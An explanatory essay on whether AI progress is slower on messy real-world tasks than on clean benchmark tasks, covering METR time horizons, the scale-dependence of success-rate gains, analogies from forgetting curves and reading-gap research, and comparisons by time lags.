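# Comparing AI progress on messy and clean tasks: why no common metric exists and what a decisive test would require

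## What are clean and messy tasks, and what is in dispute?

Researchers track AI progress mostly with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that they give to one model after another. Most benchmark tasks are clean, meaning that they are fully specified, need little outside context, and have results that a computer program can check. Much paid work is messy, with features that are rare in benchmarks, such as vague goals, slow feedback, irreversible mistakes, or results that only people can judge. AI models do worse on messy tasks, but people disagree about whether models also improve more slowly on them. The answer matters because several well-known forecasts of automation extend a trend measured on fairly clean tasks.

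### One task of each kind

One example of a clean task is fixing a function in a computer program that returns the wrong date in leap years. The function comes with a file of tests, some of which fail, and the task is done when every test passes. An AI agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) has everything it needs in the project folder. It can run the tests any number of times, get the results within seconds, and restore the old version if an edit makes things worse.

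A research team that has just finished a project and must decide what to build next faces a messy task. Nobody has specified what a good decision would look like. Much of the context is also missing, because it is in old messages or in what colleagues remember, for example about a similar project that failed. Feedback comes after a year, if at all, and even then the team may struggle to tell a bad choice from bad luck. By that time the year's budget is spent and the decision can't be undone. Team members also want different things, and a rival group may publish first. There is no automatic grader, and although experienced researchers could judge the decision, they would probably disagree.

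Most tasks have some of these features but not all. One example is in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The task, which takes a skilled person 56 minutes, is to convert data from one format to another after working out the conversion rules from example files. Part of the specification is missing, but a program can still check the output. The paper lists five ways its tasks differ from real work: all of them are scored automatically, none involves other agents, few require the solver to economise on a scarce resource, few penalise a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the solver acts on it. Witkin quotes this passage in *Against the METR graph*. The METR team also rated its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors of this sort.

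People use the word "messy" very differently. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a co-author of METR's time-horizon paper, Rein mentions a colleague who would not rate any of METR's tasks as messy, because each has an algorithmic score and instructions on what to do. Rein adds that much of the challenge in real work is figuring out what to do. By the colleague's standard, comparing the messier half of METR's tasks with the cleaner half means comparing two sets of clean tasks. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, used the word even more narrowly, listing missing context and poor definition separately from messiness as differences between benchmarks and the real world. Forecasts about jobs need the broad sense, which includes all of these features.

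### Success rate and time horizon

A model's success rate on a set of tasks is the share of its attempts that a test or a human judge accepts. If a model makes 50 attempts and the judge accepts 30, its success rate is 60%. The rate depends on the tasks as well as the model, so the same model might score 90% on an easy set and 5% on a hard one.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues proposed it to compare models of very different ability on one scale. Their tasks include picking the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds, and writing code for a graphics chip to speed up a program that simulates financial trades, which takes eight hours. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a 50% time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025,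 had one of about 110 minutes.

An AI's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. As Kwa pointed out for METR, models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they can solve. An AI with a two-hour horizon also can't be relied on to complete every shorter task. Half the attempts fail on tasks at the horizon, and the horizons that Kwa and colleagues calculated for 80% success were four to six times shorter.

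The doubling time is the calendar time the best models' time horizon takes to double. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025 in METR's original data, and notes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current figure at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year, on tasks that are still largely software.

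### A gap in level and a gap in rate

When the best models had horizons of roughly an hour, Epoch AI asked in *Where is my ten minute AGI* why people were still writing their own emails, most of which take less than an hour, if AI systems could do most hour-long tasks. Part of the explanation may be that people underuse the systems. Another possibility is that an hour-long horizon on benchmark tasks corresponds to a much shorter one on ordinary work.

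A level gap is how much worse a model does on messy tasks than on clean ones at one moment. A rate gap is how much more slowly performance on messy tasks improves over time. Researchers can find a level gap by testing one model once, but to find a rate gap they need results from several generations of models on both kinds of task.

If the horizons on clean and messy tasks differ in level but grow at the same rate, a forecaster can predict progress on messy tasks by adding a fixed delay to the clean trend. For example, if the best models have a 50% time horizon of 32 hours on clean tasks and one hour on messy tasks, the level gap is a factor of 32, or five doublings. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the messy horizon reaches any given length 5 × 3.6 = 18 months after the clean one. This lag stays at 18 months for as long as both trends continue.

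Suppose instead that the messy horizon doubles every 7.2 months. It would then take 36 months to make the five doublings needed to reach the clean horizon's starting level, and the clean horizon would be doubling twice as often during that time.

| Task length at 50% success | Clean tasks get there | Messy tasks, same rate | Lag | Messy tasks, half the rate | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
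| 32 hours | today | month 18 | 18 months | month 36 | 36 months |
| 320 hours | month 12 | month 30 | 18 months | month 60 | 48 months |
| 3,200 hours | month 24 | month 42 | 18 months | month 84 | 60 months |

If progress on messy tasks is half as fast as on clean ones, messy tasks reach in month 36 + 2*t* the length that clean tasks reach in month *t*. The lag is then 36 + *t* months, so it grows by a year for every year of clean progress. Given the same measurements today, messy tasks would reach 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work, in seven years at this slower rate and in three and a half years if the rates are equal.

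A factor of 32 is plausible. Kwa reported for METR that time horizons on visual computer use, where the model must read a screen and click, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and research tasks. He attributed this partly to poor perception, so the result is weak evidence about messiness, but it shows how large gaps in level between kinds of work can get.

A rate gap of this size would also be easy to miss at first. With doubling times of 3.6 and 7.2 months, the ratio between the two horizons takes 7.2 months to double. Kwa estimated that a single model's horizon is usually uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and by more for recent models. The errors partly cancel when researchers compare models on the same tasks, but half a year of data would probably still be too little to show whether the rates differ.

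### Similar rates, slower rates, or no answer yet

The evidence for similar rates of progress starts with METR's 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks in their set than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but that performance on the messier and cleaner halves improved at a similar pace. They did not rule out that progress is meaningfully slower on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

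Kwa, a lead author on the paper most often quoted for similar rates of progress on clean and messy tasks, seems to have expected slower progress on real work. In 2025 he guessed that time horizons on METR's own kind of task would double every three to four months, while capability on more realistic tasks would follow the long-term trend of doubling every seven months. The two rates he guessed differ by close to the two-to-one ratio in the table.

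In 2025, the software engineer Steve Newman argued that AI might improve more slowly on real-world tasks. He drew a comparison with manufacturing, where costs fall as production grows, but faster for solar panels than for wind turbines. His calculation, however, covers only a gap in the level of performance. He allowed a factor of ten because METR had timed people who were new to the codebase, and a factor of five for requiring 80% success instead of 50%. Together these make a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings, which came to 40 months at the seven-month doubling time he used. With a faster trend of 3.6 months per doubling, the same gap takes only about 20 months to close. Neither figure accounts for the slower improvement on real-world tasks that Newman thought possible.

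Nathan Witkin, a critic of the METR graph, stresses that no model in the 2025 paper got above a 30% success rate on the messier half of the tasks, and thinks this should have been the headline result. That criticism is about how well models perform on messy tasks, while his argument about how fast they improve concerns the people who supplied the human times. If METR had timed engineers with the right expertise, he argues, the long tasks might have turned out much shorter while the short ones stayed about the same, and the doubling time would then be longer. This would slow the measured trend on METR's tasks generally, including the clean ones. He concludes that the graph supports no meaningful inference at all, which is different from claiming that AI improves more slowly on messy tasks.

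Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes the most direct claim that AI is progressing more slowly on messy tasks than on clean ones. Naam compares records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from benchmarks. He argues that models handle far shorter tasks in the companies' own work than the extrapolations imply, and that the difference is growing. As evidence of that growth, he reports that the length of task models could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work rose much more slowly than projected from June to October 2026. This evidence covers only four months at one company, and it compares internal records with a projection, whereas a direct test would also give the same models clean tasks.

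A plausible mechanism behind the suspicion is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Developers have made much of their recent progress in coding and mathematics this way. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that the method works well where a program can check the answer but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Kwa argued that because developers can train on anything a program can grade, a benchmark built from such tasks will tend to overstate the models' abilities. Rein countered in the AXRP interview that if the training methods are general, developers may be able to carry them over to other kinds of work fairly easily once they have a commercial reason to. Neither argument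 establishes whether the rates of progress differ, or by how much.

Gregory Lewis objected to the question itself in 2026. Saying that one kind of performance improves half as fast as another requires measuring both in units of equal size, and he argues that no existing measure of AI capability has such units. A person who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but not 50% better. Test scores can rank people, but a ranking isn't enough to calculate a rate of improvement. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly argues that, without agreed units, the shape of a graph of benchmark scores depends on how much weight its maker gives each bit of progress.

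Time horizons measure clean and messy tasks in the same unit, but equal proportional gains may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR-style data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold rise. They draw a more moderate conclusion than Lewis and offer better estimates and diagnostic plots. Suppose that in one year the clean horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours and the messy one from 3 minutes to 30. The doubling times would be identical, but if the same curve held for messy tasks, which nobody has established, models would have made considerably more progress on the clean ones.

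## What does "20% better on clean tasks, 10% on messy ones" say?

The simplest way to look for a rate gap is to give an older and a newer model the same clean and messy tasks and compare how much the success rates rose. But "20% better on clean tasks and 10% better on messy ones" can describe several different results, so it doesn't establish that progress on messy tasks was half as fast. Suppose the older model succeeded on 60% of the clean tasks and 10% of the messy ones. If the gains are in percentage points, the newer model succeeds on 80% and 20%. If they are shares of the old success rates, it succeeds on 72% and 11%. If they are percentage reductions in failures, it succeeds on 68% and 19%, and the success rate has risen more on messy tasks (nine points) than on clean ones (eight).

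Quoting the old and new success rates removes this ambiguity, but people can still disagree about which gain is larger. In the table, the 20% and 10% are percentage-point gains, each measured in six ways ("ln" is the natural logarithm).

| Measure of the gain | Clean: 60% to 80% | Messy: 10% to 20% | Larger gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in success rate | 20 points | 10 points | clean |
| New success rate divided by old | 1.33 | 2.00 | messy |
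| Share of old failures removed | 50% | 11% | clean |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.98 | 0.81 | clean |
| Fall in −ln(success rate) | 2.3-fold | 1.4-fold | clean |
| Rise in −ln(failure rate) | 1.8-fold | 2.1-fold | messy |

Counting rows doesn't settle which tasks gained more, since anyone could add more rows. Even in the rows where clean tasks gain more, the size of the difference varies. The clean gain is twice the messy one in percentage points, 4.5 times as large in the share of failures removed, and only 1.2 times as large in log-odds.

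The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. When success is rare, doubling the success rate roughly doubles the odds, and when failure is rare, halving the failure rate does the same. Log-odds therefore behave like the second row of the table for very hard tasks and like the third row for very easy ones. Item response theory, the statistical method behind several capability indices, usually works in log-odds, but this is a convention, and the four success rates give no reason to prefer it.

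### Chains of steps and repeated attempts

The last two rows of the table rest on assumptions about how tasks are built. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model must get every step right, and each step succeeds independently with probability *q*. The chance of completing the task is then *p* = *q*ⁿ, so −ln *p* = *n* × (−ln *q*). Dividing the old model's value by the new model's cancels *n* and gives the factor by which the rate of failure per step fell. With ten steps, for example, the chance of failing a given step falls from 5.0% to 2.2% on the clean tasks and from 20.6% to 14.9% on the messy ones, so by this measure reliability per step has improved more on the clean tasks.

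Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model of this kind for METR's time-horizon data. He assumed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its half-life is its 50% time horizon. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

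The model also links time horizons at different success rates. The horizon for success probability *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(*q*) times the horizon for probability *q*, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, Kwa and colleagues measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data.

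If every task in the worked example takes a person an hour, the half-life rises from 81 minutes to 186 on clean tasks and from 18 minutes to 26 on messy ones. That is 1.2 doublings on clean tasks and 0.5 on messy ones, so under this model progress on the messy tasks is less than half as fast.

Ord no longer believes that the failure rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis, which fits the same data with one extra parameter, *k*. In this model, −ln *p* is proportional to task length raised to the power *k*. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and declines as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If *k* is 0.6 for both kinds of task, the horizons in the example grow 4.0-fold on clean tasks and 1.8-fold on messy ones. Clean tasks would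 still gain more unless *k* on messy tasks were less than about 0.43 times its value on clean ones. Hamilton estimated *k* separately for each model but not for each kind of task.

The failure rate may only appear to decline. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that tasks with constant failure rates can together produce the same curve of success against length if they differ in difficulty. The long tasks that agents still complete are mostly the easier ones, so the rate seems to fall. In a simulation where the rate was constant within every task, the fitted *k* was 0.53. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

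Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one, as reading such a curve as a step-by-step failure rate assumes. In four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, doubling the number of steps requested lowered average accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. The tasks were artificial, but the result is a reason not to treat the chain calculation as a literal measure of reliability per step.

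The chain calculation in the example also requires the model to have roughly the same chance of success on every task. A 60% success rate could instead mean that the model always solves six tasks in ten and never solves the other four. METR's data look closer to this all-or-nothing case. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when a model attempted one task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A rise from 60% to 80% may therefore come mainly from some tasks going from nearly hopeless to nearly certain, in which case the logarithm of the average success rate doesn't measure the reliability of any particular step.

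Now suppose that one good attempt among many is enough, as in a search for a counterexample to a conjecture. The model fails only if all *m* attempts fail. If each attempt works with probability *r*, the failure rate is (1 − *r*)ᵐ, and its negative logarithm is *m* × (−ln(1 − *r*)). With ten attempts per task, the chance that a given attempt works rises from 8.8% to 14.9% on the clean tasks and from 1.0% to 2.2% on the messy ones. To match the newer model, the older one would need 1.8 times as many attempts on clean tasks and 2.1 times as many on messy ones, so by this measure the messy tasks gained more, even though the four success rates are the same as before.

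Choosing the model that suits each kind of task puts the two gains in different units. An agent fixing the leap-year function can rerun the tests until they pass, so its success on this clean task depends partly on repeated attempts. A team choosing its next project can't tell which of ten proposals is the good one, and an early mistake may spoil everything after it, so a chain of steps might describe this messy task better. The clean gain is then a 1.8-fold rise in the yield of attempts, and the messy gain is a 1.4-fold fall in the failure rate per step, so comparing the two factors doesn't show which kind of task improved faster.

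### Scales with an order but no equal steps

An ordinal scale ranks things but doesn't measure how far apart they are. The finishing order of a race is ordinal, since it is the same whether the winner beat the runner-up by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 30.

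If a success rate is used only to count completed tasks, gains can be compared directly, since twenty extra successes are twice as many as ten. The comparison becomes a problem when people use the count to measure something else, such as capability. If benchmark scores are only ordinal measures of capability, as Lewis argued in *General capability* (2026), they can show that a newer model has improved on messy tasks, but not whether going from 60% to 80% is a larger gain in capability than going from 10% to 20%.

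Psychologists ran into this problem long ago in memory research. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) considered an imaginary experiment in which people recall items after 5 seconds and after 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall drops more in one condition than in the other, but this doesn't establish that people forget faster there. Researchers care about recall because it reflects how much information remains in memory, and they rarely know how one translates into the other. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two, all with recall rising as information increased. On two of the curves, people forgot faster in the condition where recall dropped more. On the third, they forgot equally fast in both conditions, and on the fourth, they forgot faster in the condition where recall dropped less.

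In statistics, an interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, as when the gain from a newer model depends on the kind of task. An interaction is removable if the scores can be transformed, without changing their order, so that it disappears. Loftus concluded that, unless researchers know more about the curve, they can interpret only interactions that cross over, which roughly means that the order of two conditions changes.

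*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The two changes are equal in kilometres per hour but very unequal in hours per kilometre, and both units describe the drive correctly.

Re-expressing the success rates can remove the gap between the two gains in the worked example. The rates rise from 60% to 80% on clean tasks and from 10% to 20% on messy ones. These ranges don't overlap, so a re-expression can stretch either one by any amount without affecting the other. Taking the square root of each rate is enough to put the messy tasks slightly ahead, with a gain of 0.13 compared with 0.12 on the clean tasks.

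Removable interactions are common in published research. Wagenmakers and colleagues went through a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and found 66 statistically significant interactions between two factors with two levels each. Only four clearly crossed over, though many others were borderline because one factor had no detectable effect in one of the conditions. *Psychology and Aging* is far from AI benchmarks, but success or failure on a task is a binary outcome, and *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a paper on research methods in psychology, lists binary outcomes among the cases where interactions can appear or disappear with the scale.

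### How much did a reading gap grow?

The closest parallel to the dispute about clean and messy tasks comes from education. Economists had reported that the gap in reading scores between Black and white children in the United States was modest at the start of kindergarten and widened sharply by third grade. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) asked how much of that widening depended on the scale used to score the tests.

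They illustrate the problem with a test that has four levels, from no skills to three, where the skills might be reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading. One group has a child with no skills and a child with two, and the other has a child with one skill and a child with two. A year later every child has gained one skill. If all three skills count equally, the gap between the group averages is unchanged. If the second skill counts far more than the others, the gap grows from almost nothing to 1.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are). If the first and third count far more than the second, the gap shrinks from 1.15 standard deviations to almost nothing.

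Bond and Lang then searched for ways to rescale real test scores that kept the children in the same order but made the gap grow as little or as much as possible. They used two national surveys, the ECLS-K (11,414 children in their sample) and the CNLSY.

| Survey and scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECLS-K, original scale | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| ECLS-K, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
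| ECLS-K, most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| CNLSY, original scale | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CNLSY, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CNLSY, most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 |

In the ECLS-K, the same answers are compatible with almost no growth in the gap and with growth of 0.64 standard deviations. In the CNLSY, the gap can even shrink, depending on the scale. Some of the scales that produce these extremes look odd, with most children bunched together and large jumps between a few levels. Bond and Lang were reluctant to dismiss them for looking odd, because nobody knows how reading ability should be distributed among young children, and incomes and wealth have lopsided distributions too.

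The children in each grade at least took the same test. Clean and messy tasks are different tests, so comparing AI progress on them has all the problems in this example and also requires a justification for putting the two sets of scores on one scale.

### Floors and ceilings

A test has a ceiling effect when it is too easy to measure further improvement, and a floor effect when it is too hard to measure any. A model that succeeds on 95% of clean tasks can gain at most five more percentage points, however much better it gets. A model might improve a lot at running a research project while its success rate on a set of very hard messy tasks stays at zero.

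Ceiling and floor effects distort a comparison of rates in opposite directions. When clean tasks are near their ceiling, their success rate rises more slowly and messy tasks seem to catch up. When messy tasks are near their floor, their success rate barely moves and clean tasks seem to improve much faster. Since benchmark tasks tend to become too easy within a year or two, the same pair of task sets could plausibly show clean tasks improving faster at first and messy tasks improving faster later, with no change in the underlying pace of progress.

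The children's tests had this kind of floor problem. In the ECLS-K, the lower half of the kindergarten scores were close together. Bond and Lang calculated that even if the Black children had received all the lowest scores, the gap at entry could not have exceeded 1.5 standard deviations. By third grade, the largest possible gap was 2.2 standard deviations. As a share of the largest possible gap, the actual gap rose only from 27% to 33%.

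Log-odds spread out scores near 0% and 100%, which helps with floors and ceilings but also magnifies random variation there. If a model succeeds on two of 100 tasks instead of one, its log-odds rise by 0.70, nearly as much as the whole messy gain in the worked example. One more success at around 50% adds only 0.04. At exactly 0% or 100%, the log-odds are infinite, so a gain can't be calculated.

Researchers can avoid the worst of this by choosing tasks of medium difficulty, but that doesn't fix the scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues regard floor and ceiling effects as one symptom of a deeper problem, and show that conclusions can also reverse when all scores are far from the limits.

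### Choosing a scale for a purpose

A natural reply is that we don't need a single true scale of capability, because some scales are much better justified than others for a given purpose. A company that gives a model 1,000 clean and 1,000 messy tasks and uses whatever succeeds gets 200 more successes on the clean tasks and 100 more on the messy ones, so percentage points are the right scale for it. If it instead pays for each attempt and keeps trying new tasks until one succeeds, the average number of attempts per success falls from 1.7 to 1.25 on clean tasks and from 10 to 5 on messy ones. The cost per success falls by a quarter on clean tasks and by half on messy ones, so the ratio of success rates is the better measure for this purpose.

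Lewis gives two examples where the purpose matters even more. For an aircraft's autopilot, only the last fraction of a percent of reliability matters, and a system that is right 80% of the time is as useless as one that is right 60%. For scientific breakthroughs, any success could be transformative, and a higher success rate is a bonus. Messy work includes both kinds of task, so even a clearly stated purpose may not give one scale for all of it.

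Education researchers have tried tying test scores to an outcome people care about outside the test. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, re-expressed scores in terms of how much education children eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the Black-White gap was large and roughly constant across grades, whereas without the correction it grew rapidly in the early years. This answers a question about children's prospects, but someone who cares about how well the children read at the time would need another scale and might get a different answer.

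Wagenmakers and colleagues likewise accept statements about the observed scores, such as that the success rate rose by twice as many points on clean tasks, but they object when researchers extend the comparison to an underlying process. Even a well-supported model of that process helps only at its own level of detail, they argue, because a more detailed model could use different quantities that are nonlinearly related to the first ones. They advise trying several plausible scales and trusting a pattern more if it appears on all of them, which the pattern in the worked example does not.

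A scale can also be used for forecasting, and its forecasts can be checked against data. If the next generation of models repeats the last gain, the success rate on messy tasks will reach 30% if the gain is measured in percentage points, 36% if it is measured in log-odds, and 40% if it is measured as a ratio. The ratio also predicts a success rate of 107% on clean tasks, which is impossible, so it can't hold for them. Later results could rule out more scales, but slowly, because with 100 independent messy tasks the standard error of a success rate near 36% is about five percentage points, which is more than the difference between 36% and 40%. Even if a scale predicted both success rates perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether one unit on it is the same amount of progress on a clean task as on a messy one.

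## Which comparisons do not depend on the choice of scale?

Some comparisons come out the same on every scale, provided that we convert clean and messy scores with the same formula and the formula preserves their order. Square roots, logarithms and log-odds all preserve order, because a higher success rate always gets a higher number.

The simplest comparison that does not depend on the scale is the direction of a change. If the success rate on messy tasks rises from 10% to 20%, models have improved at those tasks on every such scale, which refutes the claim that there has been no progress.

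Some comparisons of the size of gains also hold on every order-preserving scale. Suppose models start at 30% on both kinds of task and a year later reach 70% on clean tasks and 50% on messy ones. Every such scale puts 70% above 50%, so models gained more on clean tasks. The comparison also holds if scores on one kind of task start lower and end higher. If models go from 40% to 80% on messy tasks and from 50% to 70% on clean ones, they gained more on messy tasks, because the messy gain includes the whole range from 50% to 70% and extends beyond it at both ends.

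Both cases follow from a more general rule that one gain is larger than another on every shared scale if its range contains the other's. A rise from 30% to 70% is therefore larger than a rise from 40% to 60%. Neither of the ranges 60% to 80% and 10% to 20% contains the other, which is why a change of scale could remove the difference between those rises. Partial overlap isn't enough either. With rises from 30% to 60% and from 50% to 80%, a scale that sufficiently stretches the range from 30% to 50% makes the first rise larger, while one that sufficiently stretches the range from 60% to 80% makes the second larger.

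Models usually start lower on messy tasks and stay lower, so crossings will be rare. Researchers could arrange an equal start by choosing clean tasks hard enough that the older model scores 30% on both sets. They would then have to retest the older model, because tasks chosen for its failures will include some it failed by bad luck, and the next model would seem to improve on those even if it were no better.

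### Comparing dates at equal success rates

The lag can be used to compare rates without waiting for a crossing. It is the time between the dates on which models reach the same score on clean and messy tasks, rather than the difference between their scores on the same date.

| Success rate | Clean tasks get there | Messy tasks get there | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | month 0 | month 6 | 6 months |
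| 50% | month 6 | month 15 | 9 months |
| 70% | month 12 | month 24 | 12 months |

Converting the three success rates to log-odds gives −0.85, 0 and 0.85, but it doesn't change the dates in the table. The same is true of any other order-preserving scale, so the lags are still 6, 9 and 12 months. The lag at 50% minus the lag at 30% is the extra time that messy tasks took to get from 30% to 50%, which is three months because they took nine months and clean tasks took six. Messy progress is therefore slower on every such scale applied to both kinds of task, and it takes 1.5 times as long both from 30% to 50% and from 50% to 70%.

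Lags of 6, 6 and 6 months would instead have meant a level gap and no rate gap.

A comparison at fixed dates can give the opposite result. Suppose clean tasks reach 90% in month 24. If messy tasks improved evenly between the dates in the table, they were at about 43% in month 12, so they gained 27 points in the second year while clean tasks gained 20. By that measure messy tasks are catching up, although the lag has doubled since month 6.

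### The same dispute about forgetting

Psychologists had this argument about forgetting in the 1980s. Slamecka and McElree (1983) asked whether people forget better-learned material more slowly. They had people study verbal material to one of two levels, tested recall and recognition after delays of up to five days, and compared how much each group's scores fell between tests. The scores fell by about the same amount, so they concluded that the rate of forgetting doesn't depend on how well people learned the material.

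Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, proposed comparing the curves horizontally, by measuring how long memory takes to fall from one given level to another. He used the analogy of two lumps of the same radioactive material, one of 20 units and one of 10. The large lump loses twice as much on the first day, although both lose the same fraction of their material. After 0.69 days the large lump has 10 units left, and from then on it decays exactly as the small lump did from the start, so its curve is the small lump's curve shifted 0.69 days later.

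The distance between real forgetting curves wasn't fixed. In data from 1929, people practised a list for either 150% or 200% of the trials they needed to master it. Recall took 3.0 days to fall from 4.65 items to 2.05 with 150% practice, and 4.1 days with 200%. Loftus found the same pattern in four other studies, one of them by Slamecka and McElree, and concluded that better-learned material fades more slowly.

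Slamecka replied that this method compares memories of different ages. *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* (Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the objection with two groups, one that first recalls ten items and one that first recalls eight. Loftus would start the comparison when both groups recall eight, but by then the first group's memories are older and may fade more slowly for that reason alone. Rivera-Lares and colleagues therefore kept the vertical comparison in four new experiments, in which people saw 36 sentences two, four or six times. Forgetting was again independent of initial learning.

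The two sides mostly disagreed about which quantity to call the rate of forgetting. Wixted (1990), in *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, listed four that researchers had used: items lost per day, the share lost per day, the time to fall through a fixed range, and the time to fall through a fixed proportion. He drew two curves on which better learning goes with faster forgetting by items lost per day, slower forgetting by the time to fall through a fixed range, and no difference by the other two. These results are consistent with one another, but only the comparison by time to fall through a fixed range stays the same under every change of scale.

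Slamecka's objection also applies to AI. In the worked example, clean tasks go from 30% to 50% in months 0 to 6, and messy tasks do so in months 6 to 15, when the models are different and overall progress may be faster or slower. A fixed gap in time horizons closes in fewer months when horizons double faster, so a shrinking lag may mean only that AI progress has sped up overall. For the same reason, lags that grow while progress is speeding up would be stronger evidence of a rate gap than the same lags during steady progress.

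The lag also depends on measuring time in calendar months. Another psychologist, Bogartz, argued that clock time may need re-expressing as much as recall does, and Wixted describes Bogartz's attempt to replace it with a "psychological" time. Counted from a year before month 0, clean tasks in the example reach the three levels after 12, 18 and 24 months, and messy tasks after 18, 27 and 36. The lag grows in months, but the ratio is always 1.5, so the lag is constant on a logarithmic time scale. Forecasters care about calendar time, so this matters less to them than to someone studying, say, progress per unit of computing power.

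### How many months behind are open-weight models?

AI researchers already use time lags to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which only their developers control. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. That date was four months earlier on average, or six months if the open model must have the higher score.

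Epoch AI also reported a vertical gap of 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. Interpreting this gap requires knowing how much difference a point represents, and Epoch AI helps by noting that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about as far apart. The lag, by contrast, depends only on the order of the models and their release dates.

The lag differs between kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a difference within cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on narrow tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which would take a human expert roughly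 20 hours, it matched only a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than narrow tasks.

Even on the same test, equal scores from two groups of models may not mean equal ability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. If so, an open model and a closed one with the same public score are not equally good at the underlying work.

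### Shared levels, release dates and noise

A lag can be calculated only at success rates that both curves pass through. If success on clean tasks rose from 60% to 80% over the recorded period while success on messy tasks rose from 10% to 20%, no lag can be calculated. Testing older models on the clean tasks can help, because their scores may extend the clean curve down to 20%. In METR's 2025 data, no model scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, so lags could describe progress only up to that level and would not cover the higher success rates that interest employers most.

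Researchers also see new scores only when developers release models. Suppose new models in the worked example come out every six months. The first to reach 50% on messy tasks then appears in month 18 instead of month 15, and the lags become 6, 12 and 12 months. Progress on messy tasks seems to fall behind and then keep pace, though the underlying curves haven't changed. Lewis imagines a developer that could release one far stronger model in January 2027 or a hundred small upgrades on the way to it. The single release would give every success rate between the old score and the new one the same date, while the upgrades would give each its own.

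Loftus drew smooth curves through the scores to estimate dates that fell between tests. AI researchers can do this too, but they still have to work out how uncertain the dates are. Bogartz objected that psychologists measure the random error in recall at a fixed time, not the error in the time at which recall reaches a fixed level. Loftus and Bamber (1990), in *Learning-Forgetting Independence, Unidimensional Memory Models, and Feature Models*, accepted this as a fair criticism of the original method.

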